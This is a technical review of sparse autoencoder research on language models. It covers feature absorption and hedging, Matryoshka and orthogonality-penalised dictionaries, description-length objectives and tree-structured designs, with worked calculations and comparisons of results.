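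Peng and colleagues call composed latents "molecules" and attribute them to dictionaries with too few latents, or too few active at a time. On this view, the Einstein latent would no longer decompose into parts if the dictionary had enough of both. The GPT-2 results don't rule this out, because the number of active latents stayed between 42 and 44 as width grew from 3,072 to 98,304. A fair test would be to train GPT-2 dictionaries of the same width with many more active latents and apply a meta-SAE to each.

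Other researchers blame the training objective and have tried to change it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used meta-SAEs to compare ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries with Matryoshka ones, in which nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the activation on their own. At the largest width, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK columns and 42% in the Matryoshka columns, and the gap grew with width. Since changing the autoencoder changed the result, at least some of the overlap between columns must come from training and not from the network's geometry. The 55% doesn't closely replicate Leask and colleagues' figure, though, because these meta-SAEs had a quarter as many latents as the dictionaries they decomposed, while the original had about a twentieth as many.

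Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, also read the meta-SAE results as a sign of redundant and composite latents. In response, they selected a core of 197 latents that stayed useful through repeated training and reused those latents' encoder directions in new dictionaries.

A more direct repair is to penalise a dictionary during training whenever a meta-SAE can easily reconstruct its columns. Levinson (2026) tried this on GPT-2 large in *MetaSAEs*. At the best setting, the average correlation between the firing of different latents fell by 7.5% and an automated interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but reconstruction error increased by 9.3%. Only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary dictionary.

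Levinson's examples also include the separation of a word's meanings, which differs from decomposing a composed latent. In Gemma 2 9B, separate latents for cookies as food and cookies in web browsers replaced a single "cookies" latent. These two meanings seldom occur together, whereas "scientist" and "German" are both true of Einstein. Separating meanings makes latents more specific, but decomposing an Einstein latent would mean relying on more general ones.

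When the penalty was about three times as strong, latents were more correlated with each other than in the ordinary dictionary, and reconstruction error increased by 13 to 20%. Levinson attributes this to a strong penalty pushing directions apart even where their overlap reflects real structure in the data. He also allows that a latent for Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary element, even if it can be broken into parts.

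## 2025: nested dictionaries reduce absorption and increase hedging

Levinson's penalty pushes overlapping columns apart, whatever caused the overlap. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders target absorption more directly. A latent for "starts with S" can be inactive on "short" without raising the reconstruction error only if another latent adds the missing direction. In a narrower dictionary with no latent for "short", the same inactivity would raise the error. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues therefore trained nested dictionaries of several sizes in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

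### The nested loss

The latents have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and the sum runs over a few values of m, which in the main experiment were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last 34,816 contribute to only one. A single encoder computes all the latents, and one limit on the number of active latents covers them all, so the trained model works like any other sparse autoencoder. Versions with an L1 penalty also apply it to each prefix (the first m latents).

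The parent and child from the absorption proof show what this changes. Suppose the parent's latent comes first and forms a prefix of its own. On a sample with both features, the costs at different degrees of absorption δ are:

| δ | Parent's latent | L1, both latents | Squared error, both latents | Squared error, parent's latent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.62 | 0 | 1.25 |
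| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 2.00 |

An ordinary autoencoder's loss includes only the third and fourth columns, so absorption lowers it. The nested loss also includes the last column. Full absorption now adds 1 to the squared error and saves at most 1.59λ in L1 penalties (0.59λ from the full dictionary and λ from the prefix), so it lowers the loss only if λ is above about 0.63.

As with an imperfect hierarchy, small amounts of absorption still lower the loss under L1. At λ = 0.1, the loss on this path is lowest near δ = 0.1, where the parent's latent fires at about 0.9 when the child is present. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes a similar effect in practice. Matryoshka designs reduce "hard" absorption, in which the parent's latent does not fire, but can still show a "soft" form.

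The nested loss also protects a parent feature from absorption only if some prefix contains the parent's latent without the child's. If both latents enter at the same level, every reconstruction that includes the parent's latent also includes the child's, so the nested loss adds no penalty for absorption. This probably explains why the number of levels matters. In tests by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, three levels gave more absorption than five. Ten levels gave slightly less than five but were much worse at preserving the language model's performance.

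### Results on a feature tree and on language models

The researchers first used toy data with 20 features in a tree, where a feature could occur only if its parent did. They trained an ordinary autoencoder and a Matryoshka one, each with 20 latents. The Matryoshka version used ten randomly drawn prefix lengths at every training step, so no parent and child stayed at the same level for long. In the ordinary autoencoder, the latent for a parent feature did not fire when a child feature was present. In the Matryoshka version, the parent latents still fired, and each decoder column matched one feature with only small traces of others.

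This test was favourable because it used as many latents as features, and the researchers adjusted the Matryoshka version's sparsity during training to match the true average of 1.23 active features.

They next looked at a small language model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one that fired on female words, such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own latents, and the general one no longer fired on them. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had the specific latents as well as a general one that still fired on both names.

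The largest test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents trained on 500 million tokens. With 40 latents active on average, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption of first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

So absorption fell by about nine-tenths, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. Some loss of reconstruction would be expected if absorption had been helping the ordinary dictionary stay sparse. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, it predicted text comparably well with either design, at least with larger numbers of active latents. The nested dictionary took about 50% longer to train.

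Matryoshka autoencoders showed no such benefit on models trained only to play board games, where the state of the board supplies known features. They recovered those features about as well as other designs when up to 150 latents were active, and somewhat worse when more were. The researchers suspected that 150 was already a lot for a model with only 512 dimensions.

### Why a narrow dictionary mixes features

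In the table for the parent and child, the parent's latent alone leaves a squared error of 1 whenever the child is present, even without absorption, because no latent reconstructs the child's direction. Tilting the parent's column slightly towards the child would lower the average error. This is feature hedging, a different problem from absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied in the smallest possible autoencoder, with a single latent.

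Their data had two perpendicular features of strength 1. Feature 1 was present in a quarter of the samples, and they varied how often feature 2 occurred with and without feature 1.

| Relation | Chance of feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Chance of feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | Feature 2 in the latent | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | None | – |
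| Parent and child | 0.2 | 0 | Positive, about a quarter as much as feature 1 | None |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | Positive | Removes it |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | Negative | None |

A short calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose the latent fires at strength 1 exactly when feature 1 is present. To minimise squared error, the offset b must equal the average input without feature 1, and the latent's column must equal the average input with feature 1 minus the average without it. The amount of feature 2 in the column is then the first probability in the table minus the second, which gives 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1.

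The calculation also predicts that the offset will contain 0.2 of feature 2 when the features are independent, which is what Chanin and colleagues found. For the parent and child, it predicts slightly less than the observed quarter because it holds the latent's strength fixed. If the encoder tilts along with the decoder, the latent fires more strongly when the child is present, and the best amount without an offset becomes 0.24.

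A strong enough L1 penalty removes hedging only when the features are positively correlated. In that case, an encoder that contains some of feature 2 also fires weakly when feature 2 occurs alone, and the penalty discourages this extra firing. A child feature never occurs without its parent, so including it causes no extra firing. With a negative correlation, the encoder contains a negative component of feature 2, which causes no extra firing either. When Chanin and colleagues gave the autoencoder a second latent, it recovered both of the merely correlated features perfectly, even with the weak penalty that had allowed hedging before.

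They also computed the loss directly for a parent and child. They used a tied latent whose direction was (1 − α) times the parent's plus α times the child's, scaled to length one. The squared error at the main points of the curve is easy to work out:

| Direction of the latent | Parent alone 30%, both 10% | Parent alone 10%, both 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's (α = 0) | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Best mixture | 0.070, at α ≈ 0.23 | 0.046, at α ≈ 0.46 |
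| Equal mixture (α = 0.5) | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Child's (α = 1) | 0.400 | 0.400 |

In both columns the curve has a single minimum, which lies between the parent's direction and the equal mixture. Adding an L1 penalty with weight 0.1 left it in place. So the mixed latent here is the best single-latent solution to the reconstruction problem, not a failure of training.

### Hedging degree

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues tested one of its consequences. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent, it should lose that part once the feature gets one. They measured this as follows:

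1. Train an autoencoder on 250 million tokens.
2. Make a copy with 64 additional latents, and train both versions on the same further 250 million tokens.
3. For each original latent, subtract its decoder column in the unextended version from its column in the extended one.
4. Measure how much of this difference lies in the space spanned by the 64 new columns, and subtract the amount that lies in the space spanned by 64 random directions.
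5. Average over the original latents.

The resulting hedging degree is above zero if the decoder columns move towards or away from the new latents more than expected by chance. The measure uses the decoder because absorption by a new child latent changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder.

The researchers varied the width of autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B from 128 to 65,536. Hedging degree was especially high in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it fell steeply as width increased but never reached zero. Hedging was greater in BatchTopK autoencoders than in those with an L1 penalty, as expected if L1 suppresses mixing between positively correlated features. Very few active latents also seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK autoencoders, but much less than a small width did.

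The trend in hedging degree with width is more convincing than its failure to reach zero. Learned columns tend to lie along the directions in which activations vary most, and the small changes caused by any further training presumably do too. Random directions don't, so the baseline may be too low, and a small positive value may not indicate hedging. The absolute size also depends on the choice to add 64 new latents, since hedging degree kept rising until about 250 were added.

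In a case study of this measure, the researchers added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to fire on links to stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that introduces such links and several other kinds. This existing latent seems to have represented a parent feature along with part of a child feature that had no latent of its own.

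### Opposite responses to width

Chanin and colleagues contrast the two errors point by point:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The pressure for sparsity | Squared reconstruction error |
| Which features have latents | Both | Only one |
| Relation between the features | Parent and child | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Parent's encoder | Contains a negative amount of the child | Contains a positive amount of the child |
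| Parent's decoder | Unchanged | Contains a positive amount of the child |
| As the dictionary gets wider | Worse | Better |

Narrowing a dictionary to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging. Matryoshka training has the same drawback because its inner levels are narrow dictionaries. The innermost one for Gemma had 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was greatest in ordinary dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging.

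Accepting more hedging in exchange for less absorption still seems worthwhile. In the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench*, about two-thirds of the 16,384 features belong to a hierarchy, and the recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, so both absorption and hedging should occur. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents of five designs, despite poor reconstruction. They remained the best when the researchers changed the depth of the hierarchy or the strength of the correlations. But the Matryoshka autoencoders' average F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes on the 4,096 most frequent features. Stronger correlations also raised the explained variance while slightly lowering F1, as hedging would.

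### Setting the two errors against each other

When one feature is the parent of another, absorption adds a negative component of the child to the parent's encoder, and hedging adds a positive one. Chanin and colleagues reasoned that the two could cancel, so they gave each level's loss its own weight β. Setting every β to 1 gives the usual Matryoshka autoencoder, and setting all but the outermost level's β to 0 gives an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

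A test of the idea used a parent feature present in 25% of samples and three child features, each present in 15% of the parent's cases. The autoencoder had four latents and one inner level, which contained only the parent's latent. Training started from the correct solution, so any departure from it came from the loss. When only the inner loss shaped the parent's latent, its encoder picked up positive components of all three child features. With β = 0, it picked up negative components. At β = 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled, and the dictionary was almost perfect.

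The cancellation applies only to the encoder. Absorption doesn't change the parent's decoder, so it can't cancel the child's direction there. The decoder probably improves because a smaller β weakens the incentive to hedge.

For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and set each level's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger level's weight. A multiplier of 0.75 gives weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, from the smallest level to the largest. This setting did better than a standard Matryoshka or an ordinary autoencoder on feature splitting, classification with single latents and Targeted Probe Perturbation, and it still had little absorption. A later audit found Targeted Probe Perturbation unreliable, so the first two results are stronger evidence. Higher multipliers did better on a test of removing unwanted correlations, and the researchers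 couldn't explain why, since that test should measure much the same thing as Targeted Probe Perturbation.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues had also tried giving the inner levels less weight, but decided against it because absorption increased. Their weights were proportional to the number of latents each level adds. With their usual five levels, the innermost would get about 6% of the outermost level's weight, compared with 32% at a multiplier of 0.75. The two results are compatible if a mild reduction helps but a steep one increases absorption.

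One weight can't suit every latent, though. Chanin and colleagues repeated the toy experiment with children whose probabilities were 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5. The best compromise was β = 0.17, at which the parent's latent still absorbed the rarest child slightly and hedged towards the most common one. The earlier calculation explains why. Mixing some of a child into the parent's latent lowers the inner level's error, and the amount that does so grows with the share of the parent's cases in which the child appears, so a common child needs a smaller β than a rare one. In a language model, a single parent can have thousands of children that differ widely in frequency. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning separate weights for each latent, but leave this to later work.

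### When too few latents may be active

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if it is allowed to use too few of them at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) treat this as another form of hedging and argue that the number of active latents has a correct value. Researchers had usually treated this number as a free choice, with more sparsity making reconstruction somewhat worse.

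Their smallest example had five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of samples, so two were active on average. Feature 0 was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with five latents and a budget of 2 active latents per sample, on average, recovered all the features. They then started another from the correct solution with a budget of 1.8. The latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a positive amount of feature 0, but none of one another's features. When feature 0 was negatively correlated with the others, these latents acquired a negative amount of it, and when it was uncorrelated, they acquired none. Below a budget of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the features.

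A theorem in the paper explains why training moves away from the correct solution. Suppose features i and j are both present but the budget cuts off j's latent. If latent i tilts towards j by a small amount ε, the error on such samples falls in proportion to ε, while the error on all other samples rises only in proportion to ε². A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, so the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum.

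The theorem doesn't explain why the experiments found negative mixing for negatively correlated features and none for uncorrelated ones. It assumes an autoencoder without offsets, and its tilt is always positive because the strengths of active features are positive. The offset probably explains the difference. As in the single-latent case, it can supply the average amount of each feature, so the latents fit only departures from that average, which can be positive or negative.

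The paper's worked example for two features is also more closely related to absorption than its text suggests. Feature 1 occurs alone in 40% of samples and with feature 2 in another 40%, feature 2 never occurs alone, and only one latent may fire per sample. The correct dictionary has an average squared error of 0.4. Tilting the first latent towards feature 2 lowers this to 0.154, but the calculation keeps the second latent fixed on feature 2. If the first latent instead represents only feature 1 and the second represents both features together, the error is zero. This is the fully absorbed dictionary, which a tight budget also favoured in the earlier BatchTopK test.

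In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, budgets of 5 and 18 both led to mixing. The budget of 5 affected every latent, while many stayed correct at 18. With a budget of 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true one. Researchers commonly compare designs by their reconstruction error at a given number of active latents. At budgets below the true number of active features, that comparison would rank a mixed dictionary above a perfect one.

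Training with a low budget can also cause errors that remain after the budget is raised. An autoencoder whose budget fell from 20 to 11 during training still learned the correct features, while one whose budget rose from 2 to 11 kept many incorrect ones.

### Finding the right number

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder columns to find the right budget without knowing the features. If two latents for perpendicular features each have a component of 0.3 along the same third feature, their columns have a similarity of 0.09 instead of 0. Mixing therefore raises the average, and in the toy data the average was lowest when the budget matched the true number of active features.

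They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, varying the number of active latents. The average similarity rose sharply once fewer than about 200 latents were active. Classifiers that used small sets of latents performed best at about the same point, across more than a hundred tasks. They estimated that the right number of active latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed had fewer than 100.

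The similarity measure is lowest for the true dictionary only if the true features are close to perpendicular, which is why its agreement with the classification tasks matters. If a network places "Einstein" near "scientist", the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the correct one. The curve was also nearly flat over a wide range of budgets in one layer of Gemma. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out budgets that are clearly too low, alongside labelled tests where labels exist.

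A single budget may not suit every latent. At a budget of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed purer than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. BatchTopK applies the same threshold to every latent, so a budget can be too high for some and too low for others. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a threshold for each latent, did much better at high budgets.

The right number of active latents also depends on width. With 25 latents for the same 50 toy features, it fell from 11 to 7.6, which is the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Even at 7.6, the latents hedged because half the features had no latent. The drop supports raising the budget along with the width, as Peng and colleagues did.

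The main result for Matryoshka training, absorption rates of 0.49 and 0.05, comes from dictionaries with 40 active latents, far below the estimate of 200 to 250 for the same layer. Absorption falls as more latents are active, so an ordinary dictionary with a suitable number of active latents would probably have less absorption for Matryoshka training to correct.

### Adoption in Gemma Scope 2

At least one large public release uses nested training. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) published Gemma Scope 2, a collection of autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind listed Matryoshka training among its techniques, and the developers' post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says it was used to reduce absorption. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which uses these autoencoders, describes them as JumpReLU autoencoders with an additional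 Matryoshka loss.

The release doesn't show how well this worked. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), evaluates reconstruction, firing frequency and automated interpretability, but not absorption or hedging. It lists as open problems whether Matryoshka autoencoders help resolve feature splitting and whether autoencoders combine independent features to gain sparsity.

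Two other choices may work against the nested loss. The target number of active latents ranges from 10 to 150, and most layers have only versions with 10 or 100. The estimate of 200 to 250 is for a different model and may not apply here, but if the right numbers for Gemma 3 are similar, these low targets further encourage all the dictionaries to mix features. The developers also penalised latents that fire often, and report that an aggressive version of this penalty can eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. A feature such as "noun" is probably present on more tokens than that, so under such a penalty it can't have a latent that fires on all its cases, even if the nested loss would favour one.

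## 2024 to 2026: objectives that reward something other than few active latents

Matryoshka training still rewards descriptions with few active latents, although it also requires the early latents to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. A more basic change is to reward something else. A latent for "short" takes over "starts with S" because training rewards using one active latent instead of two, so a different objective might remove the incentive. Researchers have tried measuring description length in bits, penalising overlap between decoder columns, building a tree into the dictionary and choosing latents one at a time. Each method assumes something about how concepts relate to one another that is false for some data.

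### Counting bits instead of latents

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits a code for each activation, plus one copy of the decoder that turns codes back into activations. The description length is the total number of bits sent. They pick the autoencoder with the shortest description among those whose reconstruction error stays below a chosen limit.

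If L0 latents out of D are active, the code takes at most about L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits, where B is the number of bits for each latent's strength and log₂ D is the number needed to identify the latent. A wider dictionary therefore needs more bits for each active latent, even if it lowers L0. For an autoencoder on GPT-2 small with 65 of 25,000 latents active and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 neurons directly at that precision takes 5,376 bits.

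The other extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one latent is active for each sequence, but identifying it takes 1,999 bits, so the formula gives a total of 2,006. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently from multiplying 1,999 by 7 instead of adding 7.) This sparsest description is still longer than the ordinary one, so minimizing bits rules out the useless, infinitely wide dictionary that Gao and colleagues had described.

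Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, using autoencoders with different widths and sparsities but the same error. The autoencoder that gave the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that many digits share. Sparser autoencoders had latents close to whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments.

It is less clear that counting bits prevents absorption. Take the parent and child from Chanin and colleagues' toy data, present in 25% and 5% of samples, with fixed strengths so that only the pattern of firing has to be sent. A latent that fires with probability p costs H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per sample on average, if the sender codes it without regard to the others. In the clean dictionary the latents fire in 25% and 5% of samples. In the absorbed one they fire in 20% and 5%. The same calculation works for the three colours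 and three shapes:

| Data | Dictionary | L0 | Bits, latents coded separately | Bits, latents coded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | Clean | 0.30 | 1.098 | 0.992 |
| Parent and child | Absorbed | 0.25 | 1.008 | 0.992 |
| Colours and shapes | Six single properties | 2 | 5.51 | 3.17 |
| Colours and shapes | Nine pairs | 1 | 4.53 | 3.17 |

Separate coding favors the absorbed dictionary and the pair latents, as L0 does. Joint coding removes that advantage. In the parent-child case, neither feature occurs in 75% of samples, the parent occurs alone in 20%, and both occur in 5%. Identifying which of these occurred takes 0.992 bits on average with either dictionary. Identifying which of nine equally likely objects is present takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, whatever the latents represent.

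The absorbed dictionary appears to need fewer bits because coding each latent separately ignores how latents depend on one another. In the clean dictionary, the child's firing already implies the parent's, so encoding both in full wastes 0.106 bits. The absorbed latents are also dependent, since they never fire together, but ignoring that wastes only 0.016 bits. For a strict parent and child, separate coding favours absorption whenever the parent is present in fewer than half of the samples, which must be true of nearly every feature worth finding.

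Ayonrinde and colleagues recognised that a hierarchy allows a better code. For "animal" and "bird", the sender can say whether there is an animal and mention birds only if there is. That takes H(0.25) + 0.25 × H(0.2), again 0.992 bits. They say this always takes fewer bits than the absorbed dictionary, but their comparison codes the absorbed latents separately. If the sender first says whether the "bird" latent fires, and mentions the "other animal" latent only if it doesn't, the absorbed dictionary also takes 0.992 bits. The saving comes from coding one latent conditionally on the other, so it gives no reason to prefer either set of concepts.

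Coding unrelated features separately takes fewer bits. If two independent features are each present in 20% of samples, adding a latent for the pair lowers L0 from 0.40 to 0.36 but raises the number of bits from 1.44 to 1.51. Minimising bits therefore rejects a fused latent that minimising L0 would accept. If the features are equally common but occur together in more than about 9% of samples, so that each is present in more than about 44% of the samples containing the other, the fused latent also takes fewer bits.

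Counting the bits needed to send the decoder breaks one of the two ties. At 7 bits per number, a column for GPT-2 small takes 5,376 bits, so nine pair latents need 16,128 more bits than six single-property latents. Under separate coding, the pairs save that many bits after about 16,000 samples, far fewer than the hundreds of millions used in training. Under joint coding, the pairs save nothing per sample, so the six single properties give the shorter description however much data there is. The clean and absorbed dictionaries for a parent and child remain tied because each has two columns.

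Description length can thus favor "red" and "triangle" over "red triangle", but it gives no reason to prefer a parent latent that fires without exceptions. Even the first result needs a joint code, and nobody can list the probabilities of all combinations of thousands of latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues also had another reason to add up a separate description length for each latent, because they argue that people can use an explanation only if they can understand its parts one at a time, a property they call independent additivity. This assumption suits concepts that occur independently, but it is false for every parent and child.

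### Penalising overlap between columns

An absorbed child's column overlaps with its parent's, and the columns of pair latents that share a property overlap with each other. Till proposed penalising such overlap in early 2024, and *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the idea on large dictionaries.

Their penalty squares each latent's similarity to the most similar other column and averages the result over latents. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has about two billion pairs, so at every training step the method splits the latents at random into eight groups and compares only within groups. The rest of the training is ordinary BatchTopK. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) instead adds up the squared overlaps of all pairs in a TopK dictionary, so it also penalises many small overlaps.

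The most complete comparison covers layer 20 of two models, with 70 active latents in every dictionary. Composition is the share of decoder-column variance that a meta-SAE can explain, so lower is better.

| Model | Design | Variance explained | Absorption | Composition | Similarity to closest column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU with L1 | 0.784 | 0.371 | 0.527 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.490 | 0.354 |
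| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.349 | 0.148 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.340 | 0.112 |
| Llama 3 8B | ReLU with L1 | 0.704 | 0.490 | 0.413 | 0.517 |
| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.148 | 0.461 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3 8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.022 | 0.323 | 0.149 |
| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.070 | 0.316 | 0.107 |

Relative to BatchTopK, OrtSAE reduces absorption about three-fifths as much as Matryoshka does in both models. It loses less than one percentage point of explained variance, while Matryoshka loses three to five, which makes OrtSAE attractive for someone who needs good reconstruction. The composition scores are weaker evidence than the absorption results, which are more independent of the training penalty. A meta-SAE detects directions that columns share, and the penalty trained the columns not to share any.

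At layer 12 of Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues report that OrtSAE reduces absorption by 0.17, or 65%, which implies a rate of about 0.09. But their test of different group sizes, at the same layer and sparsity, gives rates from about 0.15 to 0.20. OrtSAE probably improves on BatchTopK either way, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

In one example of how the penalty can separate concepts, a BatchTopK latent that fired only on "Queen" was close to the sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for the word "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. One would expect this if the BatchTopK latent had absorbed the general concept.

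The penalty on two columns doesn't depend on how often their features occur, but the saving from absorption grows with the child's frequency. A single penalty weight should therefore protect a parent's latent better against rare children than against common ones. Perpendicular columns can also be the wrong ones. Like the penalties Anders and colleagues tried, this one can't distinguish the axes from the diagonals in their toy data.

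OrtSAE assumes that a network's features are nearly perpendicular. Suppose two features actually lie 60 degrees apart, as the features for two dog breeds might. If the penalty forces their columns 90 degrees apart, each column ends up 15 degrees away from the feature it should match. An input with one breed then activates that breed's latent at 0.97 and the other breed's latent at 0.26, so the dictionary is both less sparse and less aligned with concepts. OrtSAE's columns were almost as far apart as random directions, so if a language model does place related concepts close together, the dictionary could have kept little of that structure.

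### Building a tree into the dictionary

A penalty could instead add little or nothing for a parent's latent when its child's latent is active. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues described such a penalty in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2011), long before sparse autoencoders were applied to language models. Their method arranges the latents in a tree and groups each latent with all its descendants. The penalty adds up the size of each group's activations. A child counts in its own group and in those of all its ancestors, so leaving its parent inactive reduces the penalty only slightly.

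For the toy parent and child, let the size of a group be its largest activation. When both features are present, the clean dictionary activates both latents at 1, so each of the two groups adds 1 to the penalty, for a total of 2. The absorbed dictionary activates only the child's latent, at 1.41, which counts in both groups, for a total of 2.83. L1 favors the absorbed dictionary, with a penalty of 1.41 against 2 for the clean one. If the size of a group is its Euclidean length instead, full absorption still has a higher penalty than the clean dictionary, 2.83 against 2.41, but partial absorption of about δ = 0.3 lowers the penalty to 2.30. So even a tree penalty can reward some absorption. It also requires the tree to be specified in advance, and nobody has one for the concepts of a language model.

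Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, use a gate instead of a penalty and learn the tree's contents during training. Their dictionary has an ordinary top level, and each latent there has a small autoencoder with 16 or 64 sublatents. The small autoencoder runs only when its parent latent is active, and it uses only its strongest sublatent. The design follows earlier findings that language models represent "corgi" roughly as the "dog" direction plus a second direction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The loss also includes the top level's own reconstruction error, weighted by 0.1, so that top-level latents are useful on their own.

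On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the design reconstructed activations better than TopK dictionaries with the same number of top-level latents. Absorption of first letters was lower and rose more slowly with width. The top level also contained fewer duplicates for different languages. When Muchane and colleagues translated English sentences into French and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token, the two sets differed by 8.4 latents on average, against 9.8 for TopK. (The figure would be 0 for identical sets and 16 for sets with nothing in common.)

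The reconstruction results compare dictionaries of unequal sparsity. Both designs activate 32 top-level latents, but in the one with sublatents, each of the 32 can also activate a sublatent, for up to 64 in total. Some of the gain must come from these extra latents.

The gate stops a sublatent from suppressing its own parent, but another top-level latent can still do so. For example, a top-level latent for "short" can still absorb "starts with S". The rule of one sublatent at a time also assumes that a concept's children are mutually exclusive, like breeds of dog. One of the paper's examples is a "marriage" latent with sublatents for "divorce" and "engagement", and a sentence can easily be about both. Neither is a kind of marriage, so the tree records related topics as well as kinds.

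*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trains four dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 latents together and links their latents into a forest. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activation by itself with about 50 active latents. Every 5,000 steps, the method assigns each latent a parent, the most similar latent in the next narrower dictionary, leaving out the 20% that fit worst. A small penalty then pulls each parent's output towards the sum of its children's outputs. For 5% of latents at a time, training also replaces the parent's output with its children's output in the reconstruction.

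In Gemma 2 2B, for example, this produced a latent for science, technology and research. One child of that latent was for scientific disciplines, and it had separate children for the word "science" and for names such as "biology". Luo and colleagues report that reconstruction and interpretability were as good as in ordinary dictionaries of each width.

They regard feature splitting as evidence of the network's hierarchy and don't try to prevent it. If the "dog" and "cat" latents in a wide dictionary must add up to what their parent, "animal", writes in a narrow one, each child has to write the "animal" direction too. An analyst who wants the general concept has to look for it in the narrow dictionary. The penalty also relies on the children covering all of the parent's cases. When an animal without its own latent appears, the parent writes "animal" and the children write nothing, so the penalty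 counts the parent's whole output as an error. The wide dictionary can avoid this only with a latent for "other animals".

Crossed properties are a problem for any tree that gives each latent a single parent. "Red triangle" can be a child of "red" or of "triangle", but not both. In a gated tree with shapes as parents, each shape would need its own "red" latent, and none of these would fire on all red things. Leask and colleagues' Einstein latent, with parts for science, fame, Germany and a capital E, would need at least four parents.

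### Why firing together does not establish a hierarchy

Determining whether a dictionary has learned a hierarchy requires a test for parent and child latents. Researchers have usually looked for pairs in which the child fires only when the parent does. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) call this activation coverage in *Tree SAE* and show that unrelated latents can pass the test.

One of their dictionaries for GPT-2 small has a latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens. It has no clear meaning, and its column lies close to the direction in which activations vary most. Several specific latents fire only when it does, so the test treats it as their parent. A second latent fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. One of its supposed children fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent is also weakly active on those words, and the test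 counts any activation above zero.

Both examples come from Cao and colleagues' own design, in which a gate lets children fire only when their parents do, so the examples might reflect the gate more than the test. But the paper also describes a Matryoshka latent with an unrelated child at 98% coverage. In a TopK dictionary, however, all five supposed children of the latent examined were related to it.

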